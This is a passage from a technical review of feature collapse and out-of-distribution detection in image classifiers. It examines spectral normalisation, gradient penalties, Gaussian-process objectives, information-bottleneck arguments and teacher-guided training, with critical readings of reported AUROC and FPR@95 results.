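In VGG-16, the earlier layer distinguishes clothing from digits almost perfectly, but this doesn't prove that the later layers lose the difference. A detector using the last features could have an AUROC of 0.93 even if the features of clothing and digits didn't overlap at all. Also, Jimenez and Katzfuss compressed and rescaled only the intermediate outputs, which might explain some of the improvement. Applying the same compression to the last features would be a simple check.

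Neither measurement uses OOD images, so they are convenient but give only indirect evidence about feature collapse. A high ratio shows that a layer keeps some variation within the classes, but this may not include the variation that distinguishes a new class.

Jimenez and Katzfuss also trained a small network on a version of the example by van Amersfoort and colleagues in which the label depends on x₁ but not on x₂. Most of the network's hidden layers had only two units, so a two-dimensional plot could show a layer's entire output. When they changed x₂ in one training input, with only a loose limit on the weight matrices, the original and changed inputs were still separate at an early layer but appeared to have merged by the last one. When they flipped the sign of x₁ instead, the changed input was grouped with the opposite class at every layer.

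Moving the detector to an earlier layer has drawbacks. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the new classifier was 95.8% accurate, compared with 96.0% for the original, though its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The softmax entropy of the new classifiers was also worse at distinguishing ambiguous digits from clear ones, with AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.93 for ResNet-18 and from 0.98 to 0.95 for VGG-16. A system could keep the original classifier for predictions and use the earlier layer only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

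To find where a network loses the difference between dogs and cats, one could train the same kind of nonlinear oracle at every layer, on dogs and cats that the network labels alike. A lasting drop in the oracle's accuracy after some layer would suggest that the difference is lost there. A rise would mean only that the later features are easier for the oracle to use, perhaps because they contain fewer numbers and so require fewer training examples.

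## Does tying features to input distance restore detection?

If detectors miss unfamiliar inputs because the network has collapsed their features, keeping those features apart should make the inputs detectable. Between 2020 and 2022, several papers tested this by comparing networks trained with and without a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which ties distances between features to distances between inputs. The constraint works very well on two-dimensional toy data. On images, the largest gains appear in models whose training objectives pull features together in ways that cross-entropy does not, and some of those comparisons also change the architecture. In an ordinary softmax classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the constraint alone raises the AUROC by less than 0.02.

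### Two ways to constrain a network

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a gradient penalty in DUQ, their 2020 model. DUQ converts the distance between an input's features and the centre of each class c into a score K_c, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further away. The penalty is an extra term in the training loss:

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the scores changes with the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, so it discourages both too little and too much sensitivity to the input. A one-sided version penalises only gradients longer than 1, so a constant function incurs no penalty.

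Even the two-sided penalty does not rule out collapse. Suppose the sum of the scores increases one-for-one with x₁ and does not depend on x₂. Its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though changing x₂ has no effect on the sum. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does nothing in directions perpendicular to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it helps "speculative".

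The penalty also makes each pass through the training data almost four times as slow. Spectral normalisation is cheaper, but it needs a network with residual connections, whose blocks compute x + f(x). If the normalisation keeps f from stretching any distance by more than a factor c, then

(1 − c) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + f(x) − x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

For toy data, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit c to 0.95 in their 2021 paper, so each block keeps at least 5% of every distance. Their network has four such layers, so the guarantee for the whole network is only 0.05⁴, or about six millionths of the original distance. For CIFAR-10 they chose a limit of 3, the lowest value that still allowed good accuracy. With c = 3, the left side of the inequality is negative, so it guarantees nothing. For example, f(x) = −x is within the limit, and a block that used it would output zero for every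 input. If spectral normalisation prevents collapse on images, it must do so through its effect on training, because the inequality does not rule out collapse at these settings.

Other layers can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, multiplied distances by up to about 12 in the trained networks they examined, so they limited those layers too.

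### Toy data in two dimensions

The standard toy test is "two moons", two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Uncertainty should be low on the crescents and high everywhere else. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained three DUQ models on this data, differing only in the penalty. Without a penalty, DUQ was certain even far from the data. The one-sided penalty brought no improvement, and blobs of high certainty still stuck out beyond the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was certain only on the data. The comparison isolates the penalty's effect, but the evidence is coloured maps, with no measurement of the features.

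Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) compared three networks on the same data. A residual network with a softmax output was certain everywhere except near the boundary between the classes. A Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network without residual connections was also certain far from the data. The third model, a Gaussian process on top of a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, came close to the ideal of being certain only near the data. They attribute the second model's failure to feature collapse, which is plausible. The softmax result may instead reflect confident extrapolation.

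Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with cross-entropy, the case most relevant to softmax classifiers. They trained two networks on the two moons dataset, each with four layers of 128 units, and then fitted a density to the features. In the network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, the density was high only on the crescents of training data. In the network with neither, it was also high in areas without data. The constraint can therefore matter under cross-entropy too, though this comparison does not separate the effect of the residual connections from that of the normalisation.

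Two moons is a favourable case for these methods. The networks of Mukhoti and colleagues expand two numbers into 128, so they need not merge inputs, and ordinary distance on the plane is a sensible measure of how unfamiliar a point is. Neither is true of photographs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried an invertible feature extractor, which did well on two moons, but on larger datasets they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from it. Preventing strict collapse is therefore not enough to produce a useful detector, although the poor accuracy suggests that these networks were poor at classification itself.

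### Digits and clothing

When Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks trained on digits with pictures of clothing, the constrained network was by far the best. The AUROCs were:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

They conclude that feature density needs a suitably constrained network. But the three networks also differ in depth and in whether they have residual connections. The comparison doesn't include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so the jump to 0.999 could come from the architecture alone.

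LeNet's results also show that collapse cannot explain all of the failure. Its softmax entropy detected clothing better than its feature density did, although both use the same features. An AUROC of 0.842 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.44 between the two feature distributions. Much of the clothing was therefore distinguishable from the digits, and the density missed some of that difference.

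Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran a more direct test on similar images, training DUQ on clothing and testing it on digits. Without a gradient penalty, its AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.843 for a softmax classifier with the same architecture. A small penalty raised the AUROC to 0.955, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. Larger penalties lowered it, to 0.932 at λ = 0.5. Nearly all the improvement over softmax therefore came from the new output layer and its loss rather than from the gradient penalty.

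### House numbers and models that pull features together

The gradient penalty made a larger difference when van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers in SVHN. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. An ordinary softmax classifier reached an AUROC of 0.906, so DUQ outperformed it only with the penalty.

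DUQ's loss offers a likely reason. For the correct class, the loss includes

−log K_c = ‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)

where e_c is the class centre, W_c is a weight matrix for that class, n is the number of entries in e_c, and σ is a fixed length scale. This term is zero only when the transformed features lie exactly at the centre, so the loss pulls every cat photograph towards the same point. Cross-entropy has no such target. Once the correct logit is far enough above the others, the loss is almost zero whether the cats' features are bunched together or spread out. Much of the benefit of the penalty may therefore come from counteracting a pressure that a softmax classifier does not have.

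The most dramatic comparison involves Gaussian processes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two existing methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, which both put an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network's features but approximate it differently. They trained each method on CIFAR-10 with two feature extractors and measured the AUROC on SVHN:

| Method | VGG-19, no constraint | Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation |
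|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

All four models reached at least 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so SV-DKL's detection improved from chance to good with little change in accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues present this as evidence that the constraint is crucial.

However, the second column changes the architecture as well as the constraint. Unlike a VGG-19, a Wide ResNet has residual connections, and the two differ in other ways too. The comparison does not include a Gaussian process on an unconstrained Wide ResNet. The nearest substitute in the same paper is an unconstrained Wide ResNet with an ordinary softmax output, which reached 0.932. A Wide ResNet can therefore separate most house numbers from CIFAR-10 images without spectral normalisation.

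The results in the first column also depend heavily on the output model. Both entries use a VGG-19, but one is at chance (0.498) and the other is at 0.876. VGG networks trained with cross-entropy do not generally fail this test. Mukhoti and colleagues found that an unconstrained VGG-16 with a softmax output had an AUROC of 0.858 with softmax entropy and 0.893 with feature density. The 0.498 result is therefore stronger evidence about SV-DKL than about softmax classifiers.

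### Why the Gaussian-process objective rewards collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the problem to a term in the objective. A Gaussian process compares training inputs through a matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j measures how similar the features of inputs i and j are. For regression, training maximises the logarithm of the probability of the observed labels y:

log p(y) = −½ log |K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

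Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, I is the identity matrix, and |·| is the determinant. The second term measures how well the model fits the labels. The first normally penalizes complexity, because K has a large determinant when the inputs are all very different from one another.

In an ordinary Gaussian process the inputs stay where they are. When a neural network computes the features, it can make the determinant smaller by moving them together. Take two training inputs whose features are a distance d apart and whose similarity is exp(−d²/2), and ignore the noise. The determinant is then

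|K| = 1 − exp(−d²)

As d falls from 3 to 0.1, the determinant falls from almost exactly 1 to about 0.01, and the first term of the objective rises from about 0 to 2.3. This term grows without limit as the features approach each other.

The effect of merging two inputs on the second term depends on their labels. If both labels are 1, moving the features from d = 3 to d = 0.1 improves this term as well, from −0.99 to −0.50. If the labels are 1 and −1, the same move lowers it from about −1 to about −200, which far outweighs the gain from the determinant. The objective therefore favors merging inputs with the same label and keeping inputs with different labels apart.

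Van Amersfoort and colleagues base the general argument on the known result that the second term equals −N/2 for N training examples once training has found the best overall scale for the similarities. The network can then raise the objective only through the determinant. They give an informal proof that the objective has no upper limit if the network can move features arbitrarily close together and the noise can approach zero. In practice, the network's limited capacity prevents it from going that far.

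The argument explains only part of what happens to OOD inputs, because K contains only training inputs. The determinant gives the network an incentive to merge cat photographs with one another, but a dog photograph has no effect on it. The dog ends up among the cats only if the network squeezes unfamiliar inputs along with familiar ones. This happened to the starred point in the two-blob example, but it does not follow from the determinant alone.

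The argument for regression also extends only loosely to classification. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues maximise a lower bound on log p(y), which they make computable with inducing points, a small set of learned stand-ins for the training data. They extend the argument to this case because the bound becomes exact with enough inducing points, but their CIFAR-10 models use ten.

None of this applies to cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on one example's features and the shared weights W and b. It contains no determinant, and no term rewards two examples for being close to each other. Softmax training does shrink classes late in training, but through a different mechanism, neural collapse. The strength of the determinant's reward therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly cross-entropy pushes features together.

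### Changing only the normalisation

To find out what the constraint does in a softmax classifier, one has to keep the architecture and the loss the same. Mukhoti and colleagues report such a comparison in their appendix. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation and averaged the results over 25 runs. The AUROCs were:

| OOD images | Softmax entropy, not normalised | Feature density, not normalised | Feature density, normalised |
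|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.911 |

Their main results compare the first column with the last, where the SVHN score rises from 0.944 to 0.979. About half of this rise comes from replacing softmax entropy with feature density in the same unconstrained network. Spectral normalisation accounts for the other half, about 0.018. It did not improve the SVHN score for softmax entropy, which went from 0.944 to 0.941.

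On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs of everyday objects and animals, spectral normalisation added only 0.004 or 0.005. These images look much more like CIFAR-10 than house numbers do, so their features should overlap more with those of the training classes. Either spectral normalisation does not prevent most of this overlap, or the remaining errors have another cause. Both possibilities count against using it as a general remedy.

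The results were less regular when the training data were CIFAR-100:

| OOD images | Score | Not normalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Softmax entropy | 0.774 | 0.854 |
| SVHN | Feature density | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Feature density | 0.781 | 0.831 |

The 0.05 gain in feature density on Tiny ImageNet is the best evidence in these experiments that the constraint helps a softmax network's features. On SVHN, however, normalisation greatly improved softmax entropy but left feature density unchanged. If the constraint worked by moving house numbers away from the training features, feature density should have improved too. Spectral normalisation evidently changes something else about the logits, perhaps how they extrapolate.

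Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalisation makes little difference on CIFAR-10 and suggest that the residual connections matter more. A block that computes x + f(x) passes its input along by default, so small changes in the input are less likely to disappear. They support this with the VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Its feature density reached an AUROC of only 0.893 on SVHN. Adding spectral normalisation raised this to 0.896 and slightly lowered the AUROC on the other two sets.

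The VGG-16 result fits the theory, because without residual connections spectral normalisation limits only how far a network stretches distances. But comparing VGG-16 with the Wide ResNet does not isolate the effect of residual connections. The VGG-16 was also less accurate (93.6% compared with 96.0%), and its softmax entropy was a worse detector by almost 0.09, so it may just have learned poorer features.

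Mukhoti and colleagues also made two smaller changes to their residual networks to lose less information. Where a standard ResNet reduces resolution, its shortcut connection uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch; they averaged all four instead. They also replaced the ReLU with a leaky version, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, preserving differences between them. If only the normalised networks had these changes, some of the measured gain comes from the changes rather than the normalisation.

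Feature density can still fail badly in a constrained network. ImageNet-O contains photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, which its creators selected because a ResNet-50 was confident about them. On these images, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.51 for the softmax entropy of a ResNet-50 and 0.594 for feature density with the constraint. A wider residual network reached 0.632, which is better than chance (0.5) but far from reliable detection.

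### Does a stronger constraint help more?

If the constraint works by preventing collapse, strengthening it should improve detection, at least until accuracy starts to fall. Postels and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation. They then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees and checked whether each network's uncertainty still separated its correct predictions from its errors.

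Their measure orders the predictions from least to most uncertain and compares the accuracy of the more certain ones with that of a random ordering. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. They computed the correlation between this score and the strength of the regularisation. For DUQ's gradient penalty, the correlation was −0.83, so a stronger penalty was associated with worse uncertainty estimates. For the two methods that use spectral normalisation, it was −0.30 and 0.58, and neither showed a clear trend when plotted.

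Only MIR, which does not use input distance, showed a clear benefit. It trains an extra network to reconstruct the image from the features, which forces the features to keep information about the image. Its correlation was 0.76, or 0.96 when computed from ranks. Postels and colleagues report a weak relationship between the distance-based constraints and OOD detection, and suspect this is because these constraints rely on Euclidean distance between images.

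The test is limited as evidence about feature collapse because rotated digits still belong to the training classes, and separating correct from incorrect predictions is a different task from recognising a new class. The small networks also had only three hidden layers, all fully connected. If they lacked residual connections, spectral normalisation at any strength could not have kept inputs apart.

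The CIFAR-10 results of Postels and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the earlier claims. They reimplemented the feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues, with spectral normalisation, and obtained an AUROC of 0.663 on SVHN, compared with 0.979 in the original paper. Their network was less accurate (88.4% compared with 96.0%), and its architecture and training settings were different. These differences may explain the gap, but the lower score still shows that spectral normalisation does not reliably produce features that separate SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

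Their result for DUQ, an AUROC of 0.843, is easier to explain. Postels and colleagues chose the weight of the gradient penalty by validation loss, and the best weight was zero. Their DUQ therefore ran without the penalty, and its score is close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues found without it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had chosen the weight by how well the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images. Choosing it by classification performance alone can remove the penalty, because the penalty makes a network represent differences that classification does not require.

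Postels and colleagues also tested uncertainty on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Feature density separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for softmax entropy. In simulated driving scenes that grew darker or rainier, its AUROC fell to 0.467, worse than chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses density as the only warning, but it is weak evidence about collapse, because a network may classify an unusual-looking car correctly even when its features reflect the unusual appearance.

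The best detector of house numbers in their comparison, with an AUROC of 0.992, does not tie features to input distance. Its network first learns to tell individual images apart even after they are cropped or recoloured, a method called contrastive learning, and continues this training while learning to classify. On CIFAR-100 images the detector reached 0.921, compared with 0.638 for feature density with spectral normalisation. Its network also trained for longer and on more varied versions of the images, so contrastive learning may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that features that distinguish many kinds of image can help a detector more than features that preserve pixel distances between images.

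## Is collapse worse when the training data are narrow?

Training data can be narrow because they contain few classes, or because all the images are of one kind, such as microscope slides. In both cases, a network can classify its training data with a small set of features, so unfamiliar inputs should share those features more often. The evidence supports this for new classes that closely resemble a training class, but it is weaker for images of an entirely different kind. Networks trained on one kind of image often keep enough information to detect other kinds, even when their softmax confidence does not reflect it.

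### A classifier that knows one animal

When Li and colleagues used dogs as the OOD images, cats were the only animals in the training data. Fur, legs or a face would each be enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and dogs have all three. The shape of the ears and muzzle would help to tell cats from dogs, but learning it would add little to the accuracy of a classifier that can already recognise an animal. One would therefore expect the classifier to give dogs much the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance to fail to identify dogs as OOD. Its AUROC of 0.537 fits this prediction.

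An AUROC slightly above 0.5 does not mean that the features retain some trace of the difference. Suppose dogs have exactly the same feature distribution as cats, and the ID images are one third cats, one third aeroplanes and one third trucks. A random dog then gets a higher score than a random cat half the time. If cats vary more than vehicles do, a random dog might score higher than a random aeroplane or truck 55.6% of the time. The AUROC would be

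(0.5 + 0.556 + 0.556) / 3 = 0.537

Complete collapse could therefore produce the measured value.

A network trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 has to separate cats from dogs. A network trained on every class except dogs would still have to separate cats from birds, deer, frogs and horses, and some of the features it used to do this would probably also differ between cats and dogs. Li and colleagues do not report results for such a nine-class network. Their result may be due as much to the resemblance between dogs and cats as to the small number of classes.

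Their LeNet-5 was as confident on dogs as on trucks. This result avoids this problem because dogs look like neither cars nor trucks, but high confidence alone does not show that the features collapsed.

With more classes, the softmax probabilities can also depend on more directions in feature space. In a ResNet-18, they can depend on at most two directions when there are three classes, and on all 512 when there are a thousand.

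### A theorem about training on one kind of image

Yang and colleagues argue that supervised training on a single domain inevitably removes the information that identifies the domain. They split each image x into class features x_y, which determine the label y, and independent domain features x_d, which identify the kind of image. In a chest X-ray, the class features might include a shadow on the lung, and the domain features include the grey tones that mark the image as an X-ray.

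The theorem concerns representations z that are sufficient for the label, which means that I(x; y | z) = 0. Once z is known, the image provides no further information about its class. Among these representations, the theorem looks for those that minimise the information-bottleneck objective:

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the amount of information z keeps about the image, and the second rewards information about the label. The constant β sets the balance between them.

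The argument has four steps:

1. The network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x; z) equals H(z), the entropy of the representation.
2. Every sufficient representation contains all the information about the label, so I(z; y) = H(y). This value is fixed, and only a smaller H(z) can lower the objective.
3. The domain features are independent of the label, so any information about them adds to the entropy. Therefore H(z) ≥ H(y) + I(x_d; z).
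4. A representation that contains only the label has entropy H(y), which is the lowest possible value. Every minimiser must reach this value, so I(x_d; z) = 0.

Yang and colleagues reach the third step by comparing representations that depend on the class features, the domain features or both, but that step also follows from the inequality.

For example, identifying one of four equally common classes takes two bits. If half the images in each class are bright and half are dark, a representation that also records brightness needs three bits but predicts the label no better. With β = 5, the objective is 2 − 10 = −8 without brightness and 3 − 10 = −7 with it, so the representation that minimizes it leaves brightness out.

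The proof applies to any information that the label does not require, not just information about the domain. A minimal representation discards all of it, so every training image of a class gets the same features. Domain information is discarded only because, when all the images come from one domain, recognising that domain does not help to classify them. Yang and colleagues argue that broad collections such as ImageNet have almost no domain features in this sense, because their classes span many kinds of image.

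### Does the theorem describe real training?

Cross-entropy has no term corresponding to I(x; z), so it does not penalize information about the image. Its average value is at least H(y) − I(z; y), so lowering it encourages the network to keep information about the label, as the second term of L does. Yang and colleagues treat the training loss as a variation of L, but they acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

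Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training compresses representations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that small networks first fit the labels and then discard information about the input. Saxe and colleagues (2018) replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that this second phase depended on the networks' saturating units and generally did not appear with ReLU units. But they also found that networks can compress task-irrelevant information while their total information about the input keeps rising. This finding supports a weaker version of Yang and colleagues' claim, in which training reduces domain information without removing all of it.

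Mutual information is also sensitive to tiny differences between feature vectors. One later experiment used 46,650 colon tissue images from six classes. If a network gives each image a different feature vector, even if the vectors differ only in the eighth decimal place, I(x; z) is log₂ 46,650, or about 15.5 bits. The minimal representation needs at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The features of a class can therefore be packed very tightly while I(x; z) remains far above the minimum in the theorem.

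A more serious problem is that the domain never varies in the training data. A constant has zero entropy, so its mutual information with any representation z is zero, even if z is an exact copy of the image. Yang and colleagues exclude variables with zero entropy from their proofs, so the proofs do not cover the domain label when all the training images come from one domain. Domain features can still vary within a domain, as when some X-rays are brighter than others. The theorem can apply to that variation, but it does not determine how the network responds to values outside the range it has seen.

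Suppose s is the amount of green in an image and lies between 0 and 1 throughout the training data. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, s − 10) outputs zero for every training image, so it contains no information about s on the training distribution. For an image with s = 100, it outputs 90, which a detector could easily flag. A network without the unit would have the same representation of the training data but would ignore s everywhere. The theorem applies equally to both networks, although a detector using the second would miss the unfamiliar image.

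Connecting the training data to other domains therefore requires a separate argument. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a 2026 paper by much the same group, gives one for a linear network with a penalty on large weights. As in the earlier linear example, the penalty removes the response to directions that do not help predict the label, which supplies the missing pressure towards collapse. The argument covers only linear features.

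### Tests on eleven narrow datasets

Yang and colleagues tested their explanation on 11 datasets, each limited to one kind of image. These included colon and kidney tissue, satellite photographs, food, rocks, playing cards and yoga poses. They withheld about a third of each dataset's classes from training to use as OOD images from the same domain, and repeated the experiment with five random choices of classes. For OOD images from other domains, they used chest X-rays and seven common image collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

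Their FPR@95 appears to reverse the definition used so far. *Beyond the Class Subspace* defines it as the share of ID images wrongly rejected at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images, and Yang and colleagues' remarks about its minimum fit this definition. Lower is still better, but the figures below cannot be compared directly with those for ImageNet.

For the colon dataset, they started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the tissue images with cross-entropy. All but the last row of this table use that network:

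| Score | Unseen tissue classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 39.0% | 61.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained DINOv2 features | 67.4% | 0.0% |

The energy score is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images.

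A softmax confidence threshold that catches 95% of the images from other domains (OOD) would also reject 53.0% of the familiar tissue images (ID). A Mahalanobis distance threshold, applied to features from the same network, would reject only 12.5%. Much of the domain information therefore remained in the features after training, but the softmax score did not use it. The difference between the Mahalanobis rejection rates for OOD and ID images, 0.95 − 0.125 = 0.825, is a lower bound on the average total variation distance between their features, so the features are far from complete collapse.

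Fano's inequality, which Yang and colleagues use to interpret their results, also gives a minimum for the information that survived. For equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a detector with error rate e requires at least

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information about which group an image belongs to. The Mahalanobis detector misses 5% of the OOD images and rejects 12.5% of the ID images, an average error of 8.75%. Its features must therefore contain at least 0.57 bits of domain information, out of a maximum of one. The softmax result requires only 0.13 bits. Yang and colleagues read poor detection as a sign of low information, but they acknowledge later that a detector may simply fail to use the information it has. The Mahalanobis result shows that this happened here.

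The paper's abstract gives 53% for handwritten digits, but the detailed table gives 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as the average over all eight collections from other domains. Results varied widely between collections. Softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 96.1% on textures and 3.3% on chest X-rays. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on textures, at 13.2%, but worse on X-rays, at 16.7%.

Yang and colleagues argue that collapse also affects closely related domains, citing ReAct's FPR@95 of 41.0% on the X-rays. But softmax confidence detected the same images almost perfectly on the same network. This suggests that ReAct scored the images poorly, and does not show that the network confused X-rays with colon tissue.

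Results on other datasets are more mixed. For kidney tissue, the FPR@95 on other domains fell from 76.6% with softmax confidence to 3.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. For food, it fell only from 63.7% to 52.1%, while pretrained DINOv2 features had an error of 0.6%. The food network may have lost much of the domain information, although a better score might recover more of it.

The ImageNet starting weights complicate these comparisons because features learned from a thousand varied classes might have survived the later training on one domain. A network trained only on tissue could do worse. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. On the colon data, they reported a Mahalanobis FPR@95 of 57.1% for other domains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports 4.1% for the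 same kind of network and dataset. The nearest-neighbour results were nearly the same in both papers (21.8% and 22.0%), so the features were probably very similar, and the Mahalanobis results probably differed because of how the distance was computed. If so, even a network trained only on tissue can keep a great deal of domain information, at least with this loss.

### Fine-tuning a broadly trained network

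The clearest evidence that narrow training does harm comes from testing the same architecture before and after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues started with a small vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on varied images. They then fine-tuned it on each narrow dataset with cross-entropy. These are the nearest-neighbour FPR@95 figures for other domains:

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
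|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Satellite images | 0.3% | 23.4% |
| Food | 0.6% | 48.4% |
| Butterflies | 0.0% | 48.7% |

The average over ten datasets, excluding rocks, rose from 0.9% to 25.4%. The architecture and type of score stayed the same, so the additional training must have changed the features and made detection harder. Narrowness may not have caused all of the change, because fine-tuning the same transformer on a broad collection might also have reduced its ability to detect other images, and the experiments do not include that comparison. Colon tissue is also among the most uniform of the datasets, yet it had one of the smallest losses.

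Pretrained features that were kept unchanged were worse for detecting unseen classes from the training domain. Over the same ten datasets, their FPR@95 on these classes was 79.7%, compared with 61.9% after fine-tuning. A network that easily distinguishes tissue from house numbers may still give two types of tissue very similar features. Fine-tuning improves the distinctions that the labels require, which also helps detect some unseen classes.

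Yang and colleagues combine the two kinds of features in a two-stage detector. The first stage uses the unchanged DINOv2 network to measure how far an image is from its neighbours in the training data. It rejects the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images fall within. The second stage applies an ordinary detector to the features of the fine-tuned network. With a ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours in the second stage, the average FPR@95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% on other domains but barely changed on unseen classes from the same domain (64.4% to 64.3%).

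The first stage works less well when the training images are less uniform. The rock collection includes landscapes and a photograph of a marble countertop, and these outliers raise the rejection threshold. With the threshold set to accept 99% of the training images, the two-stage FPR@95 for other domains was 52.5%. Accepting 98% instead reduced it to 27.9%, but the first stage then rejects about twice as many familiar images.

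### Learning from a broader network

The two-stage method has to run both networks on every image. Teacher-guided training, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* introduces, uses the broader network only during training. The teacher is an unchanged DINOv2 network, and the student is the classifier. The method takes the teacher's features u(x), subtracts their overall mean μ, and removes the directions that separate the class means:

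u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ)

Here P keeps only the class directions, so u_dom(x) mostly describes differences within a class, such as lighting or texture. A small extra network g tries to predict u_dom(x) from the student's features. The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ [1 − cos(g(h(x)), u_dom(x))]

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and λ is set to 1 in the main experiments. The extra term pushes the student to keep information that cross-entropy alone does not require. After training, the teacher and g are no longer needed.

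The following results are for ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets. Effective rank measures how many directions the features use. It is 10 if their variance is spread equally over ten directions, and lower if a few directions dominate. The within-class share is the part of the variance that remains inside the classes. Both describe the networks trained without a teacher, and the last two columns give the Mahalanobis FPR@95 on other domains:

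| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
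| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 46.5% | 33.9% |

Almost all the variance lies between the classes for colon tissue, much as the bottleneck theorem would suggest, but almost none does for rocks. Compression does not predict detection well across these datasets, since the colon network is far more compressed than the rock network and detects other domains much better. Having few classes does not explain the pattern either, because food has by far the most classes and the highest error. One likely reason for the pattern is that many of the OOD images are ordinary photographs or textures, which look more like pictures of food and rocks than like microscope slides.

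*Beyond the Class Subspace* also measures how far features extend outside the directions that contain most of the ID variance. Its theory predicts that distance-based detectors fail when both ID and OOD features vary little in the remaining directions. But in 28 of 30 tests on the six datasets it classes as severely collapsed, OOD features extended further in those remaining directions than ID features did. The difference may be small in absolute terms, but the Mahalanobis distance magnifies it. If ID features have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, an OOD feature 0.1 from the mean adds 100 to the squared distance. This would explain how a network can compress its training data severely and still detect data from other domains.

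The teacher improved detection on six of the eight datasets. In the main results, the average Mahalanobis FPR@95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9%, or about 12 points. However, the figures for individual datasets average 22.5% and 15.6%, a fall of about 7 points. The improvement was much smaller when the student was itself a DINOv2 network, with the average falling only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, detection improves in proportion to the gain in effective rank. Its figure shows five datasets but leaves out yoga and waste, where detection got worse, even though the effective rank for yoga rose from 4.5 to 47.0. Over all eight datasets, the correlation between the gain in rank and the fall in Mahalanobis error is only about 0.5. The teacher can also harm detectors that use the logits. On the clothing data, it raised the FPR@95 of softmax confidence from 19.7% to 53.7%,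 although detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved.

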